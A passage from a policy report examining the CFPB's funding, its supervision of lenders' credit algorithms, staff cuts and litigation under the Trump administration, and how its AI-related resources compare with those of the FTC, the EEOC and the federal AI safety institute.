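Under the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 law that created the bureau, the director determines how much money the bureau reasonably needs and requests it from the Federal Reserve's board, normally once a quarter. The board then transfers that sum from the "combined earnings" of the Federal Reserve System. The board only has to check that the year's transfers stay under a cap, and does not review the bureau's plans or decide whether the request is sensible.

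The cap is a percentage of what the Federal Reserve System spent on its own operations in 2009, adjusted each year for the rising cost of employing state and local government workers:

Cap = percentage × $4.98 billion × growth in pay costs

Until July 2025 the percentage was 12%, which gave $597.6 million before any adjustment.

| Period | Percentage | Cap |
|---|---|---|
| FY2023 | 12% | $750.9 million |
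| FY2024 | 12% | $785.4 million |
| FY2025, original cap | 12% | $823.0 million |
| FY2025, after the July 2025 law | 6.5% | About $446 million |

The bureau drew a little over $700 million in each of FY2023 and FY2024, fairly close to its limit. It can keep what it does not spend. It cannot use the penalties it collects, including those from cases over faulty algorithms, to pay its staff or hire more investigators. Penalties go into a separate fund for compensating victims and, if money is left over, for financial education.

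### The Supreme Court ruling and the lower cap

A trade group for payday lenders argued this arrangement was unconstitutional. The Constitution allows money to leave the Treasury only under an appropriation made by law, and the group said Congress had given up its control by letting the bureau choose its own budget indefinitely. A federal appeals court agreed in 2022, which put the bureau's rules and cases at risk.

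In May 2024 the Supreme Court reversed that decision by seven votes to two in *CFPB v. Community Financial Services Association of America*. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that an appropriation is a law that authorizes spending from a specified source of public money for designated purposes. He concluded that Dodd-Frank specified both the source and the purposes, and that the Constitution did not require a new vote every year. Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, objected that an agency funded this way could escape Congress's constitutional control over spending.

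Congress still has some control over the bureau's funding. The tax and spending law that President Trump signed on 4 July 2025 lowered the cap on that funding from 12% to 6.5%, far below what the bureau had been drawing. Senate Republicans had first proposed zero, but the Senate's parliamentarian found that this broke the rules for budget bills. Alito's objection still has some force, because Congress must pass a new law to reduce the bureau's funding, whereas it can shrink the EEOC by approving less money the next year.

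All 11 Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee backed a bill to reverse the cut and guarantee the bureau's funding (Berry, 2026, *Senate Dems introduce bill to fully restore CFPB funding*). Republicans controlled the Senate, so the bill had little chance of passing that year.

### Whether the Federal Reserve had any earnings

The administration had already found a way to reduce the bureau's funding without Congress. Russell Vought, Trump's budget director, became the bureau's acting director in February 2025. He told the Federal Reserve that he would not take the next transfer because the bureau's balance of $711.6 million was excessive. That balance could fund the bureau for only some months.

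In November 2025 the Justice Department gave the bureau a legal reason not to request money from the Federal Reserve, based on the phrase "combined earnings". Since 2022 the Federal Reserve had often paid banks more in interest than it received on its bonds and other assets. If "earnings" means profit, the Federal Reserve has none to transfer when it is losing money, and the director can't lawfully request any. If it means income before expenses, the Federal Reserve still earns many billions of dollars a year, and the bureau's small share remains available.

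The second reading seems stronger. The Federal Reserve had continued to fund the bureau while making losses. Under the first reading, the bureau could also lose its funding when interest rates rose and regain it when they fell. It is hard to believe that Congress intended this without saying so.

Judge Amy Berman Jackson of the federal district court in Washington rejected the administration's reading in December 2025, and in January Vought asked for $145 million. A group of state attorneys general had meanwhile sued in Oregon. In September 2026 the judge there ruled that the acting director must request the money the bureau needs and that Vought's refusal had violated the separation of powers, according to *Attorney General Ellison wins lawsuit requiring CFPB be fully funded* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026). *Another judge rejects Trump's attempt to halt CFPB funding* (Berry,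 2026) notes that two other judges had issued similar decisions.

By then, Law360's *Ore. Judge Rejects CFPB Funding Cutoff Theory* called the refusal a "now-suspended policy". An appeals court could still disagree with the three judges. The rulings require the director to ask for what the bureau needs, but even if they stand, a director who wants a much smaller bureau can argue that it needs very little.

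### Examining companies without accusing them

The bureau can send examiners into a company to inspect its records and systems without alleging wrongdoing, a power regulators call supervision. Neither the FTC nor the EEOC has an equivalent power. The FTC can demand documents or order companies to answer questions for a study, but it has no examiners who routinely visit companies. The EEOC generally starts with a charge of discrimination.

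The bureau supervises banks with more than $10 billion in assets, as well as mortgage companies, payday lenders and private student lenders of any size. It also supervises the larger companies in some other markets, such as debt collection and credit reporting, and can add an individual company if it has reason to think the company poses a risk to consumers.

Examiners reviewing a lender that uses a scoring model might first request the model's documentation and a file of past applications. They can check whether approval rates differ between groups, which inputs cause any difference, and whether the reasons in rejection letters match the factors that lowered the scores. They discuss problems with the lender and can set a deadline for fixing them. Serious violations may go to the bureau's enforcement lawyers.

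Examinations are a much better way to oversee algorithms than waiting for complaints, because an examiner can see thousands of decisions and the model behind them, while a rejected borrower sees one letter.

The bureau described such work in January 2025, in a special edition of its bulletin *Supervisory Highlights*. Examiners had looked at lenders whose credit-scoring models sometimes used more than 1,000 inputs. At some credit card lenders, Black and Hispanic applicants had disproportionately bad results. The examiners used publicly available software to find alternative versions of the models that reduced the disparities and predicted repayment about as well. They directed the lenders to search for such alternatives themselves.

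This may be the most technically advanced AI work that any of the three enforcement agencies has made public. It involved no lawsuit, and the bulletin did not name the lenders because examination results are confidential. A count of the bureau's public cases therefore omits some of its most relevant work. Confidentiality also prevents rejected applicants from finding out whether their lender was among those the bureau corrected.

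### The technologists

Supervision of this kind needs people who can examine how a model works. Under Rohit Chopra, director from 2021 to early 2025, the bureau hired technologists, including software engineers and data scientists, to work with its examiners, lawyers and policy staff. Erie Meyer, who had worked with Chopra at the FTC, was chief technologist.

The CFPB placed more of its technologists on examination and investigation teams than the FTC, which put most of its own in one office to help its lawyers. On those teams, the CFPB's technologists could ask for a model's training data, its list of inputs and the company's own test results.

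Technologists also helped the bureau understand large technology companies moving into payments. This work became politically sensitive in early 2025, because Elon Musk's social network X was planning a payment service while Musk was leading the administration's campaign to cut the federal workforce.

Meyer left in February 2025. The bureau began its firings that month with recent hires and fixed-term employees, who probably included many technologists because the program was new. It is unclear how many technologists remained in late 2026. Some of those who weren't fired could have stayed employed with little to do, since Vought had told the staff to stop most of their work.

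### Circulars, a report and a rule

The bureau followed its 2022 circular on credit algorithms with a second one in September 2023 on how detailed a lender's explanation must be. Lenders often copy their explanations from the sample forms attached to Regulation B, which list common reasons such as insufficient income. The bureau warned that these reasons might be too vague for a decision based on unusual data.

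If a lender refuses a loan because its model links the applicant's occupation to missed payments, it would probably break the law by telling the applicant that the reason was insufficient projected income instead of their occupation. A card company that cuts a customer's credit limit because of where they shop would probably have to give a more specific reason than "purchasing history".

In an October 2024 circular, the bureau also advised that the Fair Credit Reporting Act can apply when an employer buys a background report or algorithmic score about a worker from another company. The employer must get the worker's permission and give notice before acting on a bad report, and the worker can dispute errors. The notice could help rejected job applicants whom the EEOC has trouble reaching, because they would learn that a score existed.

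In June 2023 the bureau published a report on chatbots in banking. The ten largest US commercial banks were all using them, and the bureau estimated that about 37% of the US population had interacted with a bank's chatbot in 2022. Most of these systems were simpler than today's language models, and the bureau received complaints from people who could not get a correct answer or reach a human.

A bad chatbot can also cause a bank to break the law. A bank generally has ten business days to investigate after a customer reports an unauthorized electronic transfer. Typing "I never made this payment" to a chatbot may count as that report. If the chatbot misclassifies the message as a question about recent transactions, it may not forward it to staff, and the bank can miss its deadline without any employee having seen the complaint.

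In 2024 the bureau went beyond advice and, with five other regulators, finished a rule on the software mortgage lenders use to estimate what a house is worth. The software relies on past sales and other data. If it undervalues houses in a Black neighborhood because past sales there reflected discrimination, owners may be unable to refinance or may get less money when they sell. The rule requires lenders that use such software to adopt quality controls that give high confidence in the estimates, protect data from manipulation, prevent conflicts of interest and include testing on random samples. The regulators added a requirement to comply with laws against discrimination.

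The rule leaves the design of these controls to lenders, which makes it flexible but hard to enforce without examiners. It took effect on 1 October 2025, by which time the staff who would have to check the controls were fighting to keep their jobs.

### Cases over automated systems

In August 2022 the bureau took action against Hello Digit, whose app automatically moved money from users' checking accounts into savings. The app used an algorithm to calculate how much to move and when, based on each user's income and spending. The company guaranteed that the app would not cause overdrafts and promised to cover the fees if it did. The bureau found that the app regularly caused overdrafts and that the company often refused to pay. Hello Digit had received almost 70,000 reimbursement requests. It had to pay at least $68,145 to users and a $2.7 million penalty.

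The bureau compared a promise with the results, much as the FTC did when it challenged exaggerated claims about AI, so it did not have to show that the algorithm was badly designed. The algorithm still caused the harm, which the company knew about from its customers' complaints.

Two bigger cases that year involved automated fraud detection. Bank of America distributed unemployment benefits on prepaid cards during the pandemic and used a simple automated filter to decide which accounts looked fraudulent. The filter froze the accounts of people who had done nothing wrong, some of whom had no other income. The bureau fined the bank $100 million, and another regulator fined it $125 million. In December 2022 the bureau reached a $3.7 billion settlement with Wells Fargo over a long list of violations. Among them, the bank had frozen more than a million accounts because a faulty automated filter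 flagged deposits as possibly fraudulent, when it could have taken less drastic steps.

Both filters were much cruder than a modern machine-learning model, though they fit the broad definition of automated systems in the 2023 joint statement. Counting the full $3.7 billion Wells Fargo case as AI enforcement would be misleading, because the frozen accounts were only one part of it. The cases do show that a simple system can do great damage when a bank applies it to millions of people and gives them no quick way to appeal.

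The bureau can order refunds in cases like these under its own statute, while the FTC lost its usual means of obtaining them in 2021. The bureau has returned $21 billion to consumers over 15 years, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office. Little of that came from cases about algorithms, but the same power would apply if a lender wrongly charged people more because of a model.

### Staff cuts and the lawsuits over them

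The bureau had about 1,700 employees when Vought took over. He closed its headquarters and told staff to stop nearly all work. Employees' unions and other groups sued, arguing that the president could not shut down an agency that Congress had created. In March 2025 Jackson temporarily barred mass firings.

An appeals court loosened that order in April, and within days the bureau sent dismissal notices to almost 1,500 people. Jackson intervened again. In August an appeals panel sided with the administration, but in December the full court set aside that decision to hear the case itself. Most of the employees stayed on the payroll throughout, though many left rather than wait for the outcome.

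The Justice Department submitted a plan for smaller cuts in March 2026. It would reduce the workforce by about two-thirds, compared with up to 90% in the earlier attempt, according to Reuters' *US appeals court blocks Trump admin from enacting new plans to slash* (2026). Law360's *DC Circ. Sends CFPB Layoff Fight Back To District Court* said the same plan would lay off around half of the "remaining workforce". The two descriptions are compatible if Reuters counted from the staff level before the departures. Cutting two-thirds of 1,700 staff would leave fewer than 600, about half of a workforce that had already shrunk to about 1,150.

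On 19 June the appeals court sent the case back to Jackson. It refused to give her a deadline or to let the cuts begin in the meantime.

The administration had other ways to reduce the staff. In May the bureau announced that it would reassign everyone to Washington, which Reuters said was likely to drive resignations. Examiners would probably be affected most, since many of them live around the country near the companies they visit.

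Vought's term as acting director ended on 1 August, and Mark Paoletta, the bureau's chief legal officer, took over (Berry, 2026, *CFPB gets another acting director as OMB's Vought exits*). Trump's choice for permanent director was Brian Johnson, a Capital One executive who had been the bureau's deputy director in Trump's first term. Johnson told a Senate hearing that he had an "open mind" about how many people the bureau needs (Law360, *Trump CFPB Pick Says He Has 'Open Mind' On Staffing Levels*).

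The Senate Banking Committee approved Johnson's nomination by 13 votes to 11 on 17 September and sent it to the full Senate. Reuters' *US Senate panel votes to advance Trump pick for consumer watchdog* (2026) reported that the administration had paused the mass firings so that he could decide whether to go ahead with them. The pause did not put people back to work. Sweet (2026) reported in *Trump names former CFPB official Brian Johnson to be agency's next permanent* that when Trump chose Johnson in June, the bureau had been largely inoperable since the change of administration, and much of its recent activity had gone into undoing its earlier work.

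### What examiners may no longer look for

Paoletta had narrowed the bureau's role in an April 2025 memo to staff. The bureau would halve the number of examinations, concentrate on the largest banks and leave more of the other work to the states. It would give priority to fraud with identifiable victims and bring racial discrimination cases only when it could prove intent. Under that policy, examiners would have had no reason to pursue the disparities described in *Supervisory Highlights* in January 2025.

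The guidance that Vought withdrew in May 2025 included the advice on algorithmic credit decisions and scores for workers. The April 2026 fair lending rule then codified the new approach by removing disparate impact from Regulation B.

The bureau argues that the wording of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, unlike that of some other anti-discrimination laws, does not provide for disparate-impact liability, according to WBK's *CFPB Adopts Final Amendments to ECOA Regulations*, a law firm's summary. The argument is serious. In 2015 the Supreme Court accepted disparate impact under the Fair Housing Act partly because that law contains language about the effects of a practice, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has no obvious equivalent.

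Opponents rely more on history. The NCLC points to 50 years of agreement among Congress, the courts and regulators, including the bureau under three earlier administrations. Congress presumably knew how regulators were reading the law and could have corrected them. The bureau received about 64,500 comments on its proposal, most of them opposed, and adopted it as written, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*. Those comments will not matter much to a judge deciding what the statute means.

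The rule's second change, which may matter almost as much for algorithms, narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying for credit. The ban now focuses on statements of intent to discriminate, according to the CFPB's page on the regulation, *12 CFR Part 1002*. The old version stopped lenders from avoiding Black communities when choosing where to open branches or advertise, according to Rouzer. An advertising algorithm that rarely shows mortgage offers to people in one neighborhood doesn't make a statement to them, so the narrower ban probably wouldn't cover it.

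The third change bars lenders from using race, color, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies for special credit programs. Law360's *CFPB Scraps 'Outdated' Credit Access Program Guidelines* reported that in June the bureau also withdrew a 2020 advisory on how to set up such programs, calling it "now outdated". The advisory dated from Trump's first term, so the new policy breaks with his earlier appointees as well as with Biden's.

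Odette Williamson of the National Consumer Law Center argued that credit discrimination persists "in new and disguised ways in the age of AI-enhanced financial products". The center's evidence is mostly about lending in general, such as a finding that lenders deny mortgages to applicants of color more often than to white applicants with similar credit scores, incomes and loan sizes. That gap could come from a loan officer, a model or some unmeasured difference between applicants. Examiners with access to the model could find out the cause, which is a good reason to give them that access even if the law does not treat every disparity as a violation.

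### The dispute over what the bureau is for

Trump and other senior officials have called for abolishing the bureau, which they consider a politicized burden on free enterprise. In July 2026 Vought told a House committee that the bureau should not "exist in its current form" and asked Congress to limit its money and powers further, according to Law360's *'Bind Our Agency': Vought Urges House To Curb CFPB Powers*. He wanted the limits to bind future directors, who could otherwise restore what he had cut.

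Vought's request makes sense even to someone who disagrees with him. The bureau's single director can change its priorities quickly, and lenders have had to adjust after each change of president. A lender that paid to search for less discriminatory models in 2024 because examiners told it to may feel foolish in 2026. This uncertainty is a reason to write clearer rules, but it doesn't explain why the bureau should stop examining companies or refuse its own funding.

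Democrats and other defenders of the bureau say weakening it benefits the financial industry at consumers' expense. Its defenders on the Senate committee also objected that Johnson was too close to the companies he would oversee. Industry experience could help a director understand how banks use AI, but it could also make him more sympathetic to their complaints about examiners.

The states can take on some of the work, as Paoletta proposed, because Dodd-Frank lets them enforce much of federal consumer finance law and they have their own laws. In July 2025 Massachusetts reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student loan company, over an AI underwriting model. The state alleged that the model used the average default rate at an applicant's college, which disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants, and that the company had failed to test for such effects. The bureau has now given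 up cases of this kind, and Massachusetts could act only for borrowers in the state.

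## The resources side by side

Of the four bodies, only the institute has a published figure for AI work, up to $10 million a year. The FTC, the EEOC and the CFPB pay for AI cases out of their general budgets and don't record the cost separately, which leaves much of the information needed for a fair comparison unknown.

### FY2024 and FY2026

FY2024 was the institute's first year with an appropriation and the last full fiscal year of the Biden administration.

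| FY2024 | Total budget | Money identifiably for AI | Staff identifiably on AI | Legal powers | New AI enforcement actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institute | Up to $10 million | Up to $10 million | Unknown | None to compel; voluntary testing agreements | None |
| FTC | $425.7 million | Unknown | Unknown; about two dozen technologists planned, for all subjects | Demand documents, sue, obtain orders | At least six |
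| EEOC | $455.0 million | Unknown | Unknown | Investigate charges, sue private employers | None found; one court brief |
| CFPB | A little over $700 million | Unknown | Unknown | Examine lenders, sue, order refunds | None found; examinations are confidential |

The FTC's six actions are the Rite Aid case of December 2023 and the five cases of Operation AI Comply. During the same period, the EEOC filed its brief in the Workday case in April 2024, and CFPB examiners were probably already studying the credit-scoring models they described in January 2025. The FTC's FY2025 request omits even the cost of its Office of Technology, as the Future of Life Institute's *Office of Technology* points out.

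FY2026 is the latest year for which Congress has settled the FTC and EEOC budgets. The table's last column covers October 2025 to early December 2026.

| FY2026 | Total budget | Money identifiably for AI | Staff identifiably on AI | Legal powers | New AI enforcement actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institute | Up to $10 million | Up to $10 million | Unknown; some of the 82 FTEs planned for NIST's whole AI program | None to compel | None |
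| FTC | $383.6 million | At least $10 million for the Take It Down Act, only partly about AI; otherwise unknown | Unknown | As in FY2024, plus the Take It Down Act | At least one; the Rytr order set aside |
| EEOC | $435.4 million | Unknown | Unknown | As in FY2024, with disparate impact a low priority | None found |
| CFPB | Unknown; $145 million requested in January 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | As in FY2024, but without disparate impact in lending since July 2026 | None found |

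The $10 million for the Take It Down Act is the minimum that the FY2026 spending law requires the FTC to spend on the act from its budget. The agency's acting inspector general puts the cost of a secure reporting system, procedures for dealing with victims and trained staff at about the same amount (Gould, 2026, *FY 2025 Report on the FTC's Top Management and Performance Challenges*). Not all of this money is for AI, because the act covers real intimate images as well as deepfakes.

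Congress set $10 million as a minimum for the FTC's work on this one law but as a maximum for the institute, so it guaranteed the FTC more for that law than it guaranteed the institute for all its work. The requirement also deepens the budget cut for the FTC's other work, leaving at most $373.6 million, about 12% less than the agency's whole budget in FY2025.

### Two misleading comparisons

In FY2024 the three enforcement agencies had close to $1.6 billion between them, nearly 160 times the institute's maximum, but most of that money had nothing to do with AI. It paid for merger reviews, mediation of ordinary workplace disputes, inspections of mortgage companies, and rent.

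Comparing the institute with only the agencies' technology teams understates enforcement capacity, because it leaves out the lawyers and investigators who bring most of the cases. Two dozen FTC technologists would cost about $5.7 million a year in pay and benefits, a little over half of the institute's maximum. The EEOC asked for only $1.17 million for AI in FY2025 and didn't get the increase. These figures exclude, for example, an FTC lawyer who spends a year on a company selling worthless "AI-powered" online stores, which is AI enforcement even if no technologist looks at the software.

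A better figure for the FTC would include part of the cost of its ordinary staff. The four consumer protection divisions that handle most AI subjects planned to spend $63.5 million in FY2026, and the institute's $10 million is about 16% of that. If those divisions spend more than about a sixth of their time on AI, the FTC spends more on AI enforcement than the institute spends in total; otherwise, the institute may well spend more.

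Complaint counts give a rough idea of the real share of consumer protection spending that goes to AI. In FY2025 the FTC filed 49 consumer protection complaints, and at least three of them (Evolv, IntelliVision and Workado) were about AI. The FTC's *Congressional Budget Justification Fiscal Year 2027* puts the direct cost of consumer protection at about $126 million a year. If every complaint took the same effort, the three AI complaints would account for about $7.7 million of that.

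Disproving a claim of 98% accuracy is much easier than suing Amazon, so the three cases probably cost less than this estimate. However, the estimate leaves out AI investigations that ended without a complaint. It is a guess, but it puts the FTC's AI enforcement in the same range as the institute's budget, while the ratio between the headline figures is about 40 to one.

The EEOC and the CFPB don't publish enough for even this kind of guess. The EEOC has brought no recent AI case to count, and the CFPB did its most technical work in examinations whose number and cost are confidential.

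These comparisons cannot show whether $10 million is enough for the institute's own job. Its British counterpart is a more useful comparison because it also tests advanced models. The American institute has about one-eighth of that body's annual budget, according to ABC News, so it is small by that standard, however it compares with the FTC.

### What $10 million would buy

In its *Congressional Budget Justification Fiscal Year 2025*, the FTC asked for $12.98 million to pay 55 more people, or $236,000 each in pay and benefits. At that rate, $10 million would pay for about 42 people for a year.

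The FTC asked for another $3.4 million for employees' desks, computers, software and training, which raises the cost of each post to $298,000. The cost is higher still if it includes an equal share per employee of the whole consumer protection budget, including the complaint center and public education.

| Costs included | Cost per post | Posts for $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Pay and benefits for the 55 posts | $236,000 | About 42 |
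| The same, plus rent, equipment and training | $298,000 | About 34 |
| All consumer protection spending, FY2026 plan | $366,000 | About 27 |

The first figure is consistent with later data. For FY2027 the FTC asked for $282.2 million to pay 1,183 people, or about $239,000 each, which again gives 42 posts.

The FTC had nine technologists before it set up the Office of Technology, according to Digiday's *As the FTC takes aim at tech giants*. It later planned to have two dozen. With $10 million, it could add 42 people, nearly tripling that planned number. The nine further technologists Khan requested for FY2025 would have cost about $2.1 million in pay, or $2.7 million with overheads.

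The institute probably pays fewer than 42 people from its own budget. NIST doesn't publish a headcount for it, but at NIST's average pay costs, the budget would cover about that many people at most, and it also has to cover computing and outside research. A very small share of the FTC's total budget would therefore exceed the likely payroll of the federal office that tests the world's most advanced AI models.

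The estimate doesn't account for differences between jobs, because the $236,000 is an average for many kinds of work. Of the 55 posts, 20 were for antitrust staff and only 19 were in consumer protection or the Office of Technology. Good AI specialists may also be unwilling to work for an average federal salary, which would leave the agency with vacancies instead of higher costs.

Hiring takes time even when an agency has the money. Between the change of administration in January 2025 and the end of September, the FTC hired only three attorneys, according to Gould. It then began recruiting another 15, along with ten paralegals and seven statisticians. An extra $10 million in the middle of that period would have paid for few investigations before the year ended.

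The cost of a post also excludes the fees of expert witnesses, which the FTC finds hard to predict. A complicated AI case could need a computer scientist to explain a model to the court and an economist to estimate the harm, as well as the agency's own lawyers. The FTC also won a $14.6 million grant, more than the institute can spend in a year, from the federal Technology Modernization Fund to build a data analysis system. This money is outside the FTC's annual budget. Gould mentions the grant as part of the effort to control expert costs, not as an AI project, but the system might help in cases that depend on large amounts of company data.

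### The trouble with headcounts

The people who work on AI are hard to count. The FTC's figure of about two dozen technologists seems to use a narrow definition. In its 2024 staff report, the FTC noted that people with technical jobs also work in its economics bureau, its privacy division and the division that manages litigation software. A narrow count would miss a privacy investigator who has learned to read a model's technical documentation, but a broad one would include someone who maintains a document database.

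Official staffing tables can also differ from the number of people at work. The FTC's FY2026 plan assigns 71 full-time equivalents to privacy and identity protection. But figures that Hughes (2025) obtained under the Freedom of Information Act for *FTC's privacy division saw less reduction than average from Trump personnel cuts* show that the division started 2025 with 48 full-time employees and had lost four by August. The plan's figure is almost 50% higher than the division's headcount at the start of 2025, possibly because it includes staff in regional offices who spend part of their time on privacy.

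Hughes' figures also show that the agency's total is a poor guide to what happened to its AI work. About 250 people left the FTC in FY2025, nearly double the usual number, but the privacy division lost only about 8% of its staff. The Office of Technology seems to have fared worse. It lost people in the firings, and the FTC's December 2025 organization chart lists only an acting head.

Ferguson told Congress he had "no doubt" that 1,100 employees could accomplish the FTC's mission, Godoy reported. His argument is reasonable, since the agency had between 1,100 and 1,160 full-time equivalents throughout the 2010s. Since then, however, a 2021 Supreme Court ruling has pushed many refund cases into the slower two-stage process, and a second ruling, in 2023, has let companies challenge the constitutionality of the administrative stage before it is over. The same number of lawyers can now finish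 fewer of these cases, though the FTC told Gould that courts had so far rejected or declined to address such challenges to its procedures.

### Counting cases

Enforcement actions are easier to count than staff, but a count gives equal weight to cases of very different sizes. Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle the FTC's case over Prime subscriptions, about 13,000 times what DoNotPay paid for exaggerating its chatbot's abilities.

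Weighting cases by money would create a different distortion. When the FTC settled with the operator of a pornography site that had failed to block thousands of abusive and nonconsensual images and videos, it obtained no money for the victims because it could not calculate their financial loss, according to Gould. AI cases can have the same problem. A shopper whom Rite Aid's cameras wrongly identified as a thief suffered a real injury, but one with no documented dollar value.

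Which year a case counts toward is often arbitrary. The FTC announced all five Operation AI Comply cases in the last month of FY2024. A delay of a few weeks would have cut that year's total from six to one and made FY2025 look like the agency's busiest year for AI enforcement. One of the five, the suit against Ascend, appears again among the FY2025 accomplishments in the FY2027 budget request because the settlement came later, so the Khan and Ferguson commissions can both claim it. A count of new cases also doesn't go down when an agency abandons an old one, as the FTC did with Rytr.

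Guidance can change companies' behavior without an enforcement case. A lender that replaced an opaque credit model after reading the CFPB's 2022 circular would have done what the bureau wanted without appearing in the bureau's enforcement record. Good guidance could even reduce the number of cases if enough companies comply. It is impossible to know how often companies responded this way, and the lawyers who advised them to take the agencies seriously had an interest in selling compliance work.

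The institute has brought no enforcement actions because it has no power to bring them. It does have some commercial influence. NIST reports that, under an agreement with the General Services Administration, the institute's evaluations are to support federal purchasing of AI, so a developer could lose a government customer after a bad result. It makes more sense to count the institute's publications, though this also requires care. The Associated Press report that the institute had stopped publishing its research was too broad. Since it was renamed in autumn 2026, the institute has released advice on handling incidents that occur while developers train or test models, and a draft guide to measuring "uplift", the difference an AI system makes to what people can do. It is taking comments on the draft until February 2027.

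The institute seems to have stopped publishing at least some test results. In August, members of Congress began asking why it was no longer releasing reports on how safely certain systems performed, according to ABC News. General advice on testing is useful to other laboratories, but the public can't learn from it which models failed.

### Similar budgets, different results

The FTC, the EEOC and the institute each received almost exactly the same amount in FY2025 as in FY2024, but the presidency changed hands nearly four months into the fiscal year. FY2025 is therefore a rough test of how a change in leadership affects agencies when their funding stays flat. A 5.2% federal pay raise in 2024 complicates the comparison, because it came without extra funding and made each employee more expensive. But the raise cannot explain why an agency would withdraw its guidance or change its position on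 what is illegal.

The Rytr case is the clearest example at the FTC of a loss that restoring the agency's budget would not reverse. The FTC had already paid for the investigation and won an order, but in December 2025 a commission with different members cancelled the order under the same statute and on the same facts.

The CFPB still had $711.6 million in hand when Vought halted most of its activity in February 2025, five months before Congress lowered the bureau's funding cap.

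The institute had a similar year in 2026, again with $10 million. The administration hired a director in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since held both jobs, ABC News reported. In October the administration was planning to move three of the institute's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the planned move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department, according to Reuters.

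Critics of the move fear that officials will alter or suppress findings awkward for the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could give the institute more prominence and perhaps a larger budget. Both could happen, and an institute with more money that kept more of its results private would look stronger in the tables above but be less useful to everyone outside the government.

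The EEOC's budget was $455 million in each of FY2023, FY2024 and FY2025. It filed 143 lawsuits in FY2023 and 94 in FY2025, a fall of about a third, while its staff shrank by about 7%. Rising pay costs explain some of the staff loss. But for much of 2025 the agency also lacked the third commissioner it needed to approve a novel case, which more money could not have fixed.

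## Whether the money came from a shared pool

Congress funds the institute and the EEOC through the same spending bill. It funds the FTC through a different bill, and the CFPB gets its money from the Federal Reserve. So only the EEOC directly shares a pool with the institute. That pool held $78 billion in FY2026, and budgets since FY2023 show little sign that the institute's money came at the EEOC's expense. Competition for skilled staff and for lawmakers' attention is harder to rule out.

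### How Congress divides the money

The House and Senate appropriations committees each have an overall limit on the money they can provide for the year. Each committee splits that amount among its 12 subcommittees. A subcommittee's share, called its allocation, is the ceiling for one spending bill. The subcommittee then divides the money among accounts, such as the one that pays for NIST's laboratories.

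A subcommittee that wants to give one agency more money can take it from another agency in the same bill or find savings that count against the total. It can also ask the full committee for a larger allocation, which usually means a smaller one for another subcommittee.

| Body | Where its money comes from | What it shares with the institute |
|---|---|---|
| Institute | NIST's research account, in the Commerce, Justice, Science bill | |
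| EEOC | Its own account in the Commerce, Justice, Science bill | The bill's allocation |
| FTC | The Financial Services and General Government bill, partly offset by fees | Only the overall limit |
| CFPB | Transfers from the Federal Reserve | Nothing |

The Commerce, Justice, Science bill funds programs as varied as the FBI, federal prisons, weather satellites, the census and the Moon program. According to Congressional Research Service figures, the Justice Department and NASA together received about three-quarters of the bill's FY2026 appropriations, and the EEOC received about half of one percent.

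Congress added a further limit in 2023, when the law that ended that year's dispute over the federal debt limit capped total annual appropriations for FY2024 and FY2025, with one cap for defense and another for everything else. The institute, the EEOC and the FTC all came under the nondefense cap, so in principle each dollar for one of them left a dollar less for the other two and hundreds of other programs.

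The cap on nondefense spending linked the institute's funding to the enforcement agencies' only very distantly. Akin's *"Group of Four" Call on Appropriators to Fund AI Safety Institute* (2024) reported the senators' request for the institute alongside the $772.7 billion that congressional leaders agreed on for nondefense programs in January 2024. The $10 million for the institute was about one dollar in every 77,000 of that total. The cap was also less binding than it appeared, because the law allowed only about $704 billion and the leaders added the rest through side agreements. By FY2026, when Congress cut both the EEOC and the FTC, the caps had expired.

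### Where the $10 million could have gone

If Congress had given the institute nothing in FY2026, the $10 million would probably have stayed at NIST. NIST would still have had to spend at least $55 million on AI research, perhaps by funding more evaluations of deepfakes.

To help the EEOC, appropriators would have had to move $10 million from NIST's research account to the EEOC's. Both accounts are in the same bill, so the subcommittees could have done this without changing any other subcommittee's allocation. But they could just as easily have spent the money on the FBI or a satellite.

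Moving the money to the FTC would have been more complicated. The full committees would have had to shrink the Commerce, Justice, Science allocation and enlarge the Financial Services one. The Financial Services subcommittees would then have had to choose the FTC over the other agencies in their bill, which include the Internal Revenue Service and the federal courts. The CFPB could not have received the money unless Congress changed how it funds the bureau.

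### How fixed the pool is

Strictly speaking, a shared pool is a fixed sum. The Commerce, Justice, Science bill only roughly fits that definition, because the House and Senate start with different totals and then negotiate. For FY2027, the House allocation is $77.341 billion, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill*. The Senate committee's bill totals $81.06 billion, a difference of $3.7 billion, or about 370 times the institute's budget.

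Accounting rules also let appropriators provide more money than the bill officially costs. The FY2026 law provided $82.6 billion in new appropriations, but its official cost was $78.0 billion. Part of the difference came from rescissions, which cancel money that Congress provided earlier and agencies have not spent. Another part came from limits on payments out of the Crime Victims Fund, which holds criminal fines. When Congress delays those payments, budget rules can count the delay as a saving, and appropriators can spend that amount elsewhere in the bill. In FY2024, the year the institute got its first money, rescissions in this bill totaled $13.7 billion.

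A subcommittee that wanted to fund both the institute and a larger EEOC therefore had several ways to find $10 million, and the EEOC's budget was never the obvious source. However, other subcommittees and party leaders want the same savings.

### How much the institute could have cost the EEOC

The FY2026 bill provided $78.0 billion, of which $71.4 billion was for nondefense programs, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee Majority's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act, 2026*. The institute's $10 million was about 0.013% of the bill's total and 0.5% of NIST's budget, and it equaled 2.3% of the EEOC's budget.

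These percentages can make the institute look trivial or fairly expensive. If Congress had divided the $10 million among all the agencies in the bill in proportion to their size, the EEOC would have received about $56,000, about a third of the annual cost of one employee. If Congress had given the EEOC the full $10 million, the agency could have paid for about 57 people, or 3% of its planned staff.

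The smaller figure is the better estimate of what the EEOC lost because of the institute, since there is no reason to think Congress would otherwise have given the money to the EEOC first. But 57 more people would have helped an agency that was losing staff, and advocates can reasonably argue that Congress should have funded them instead.

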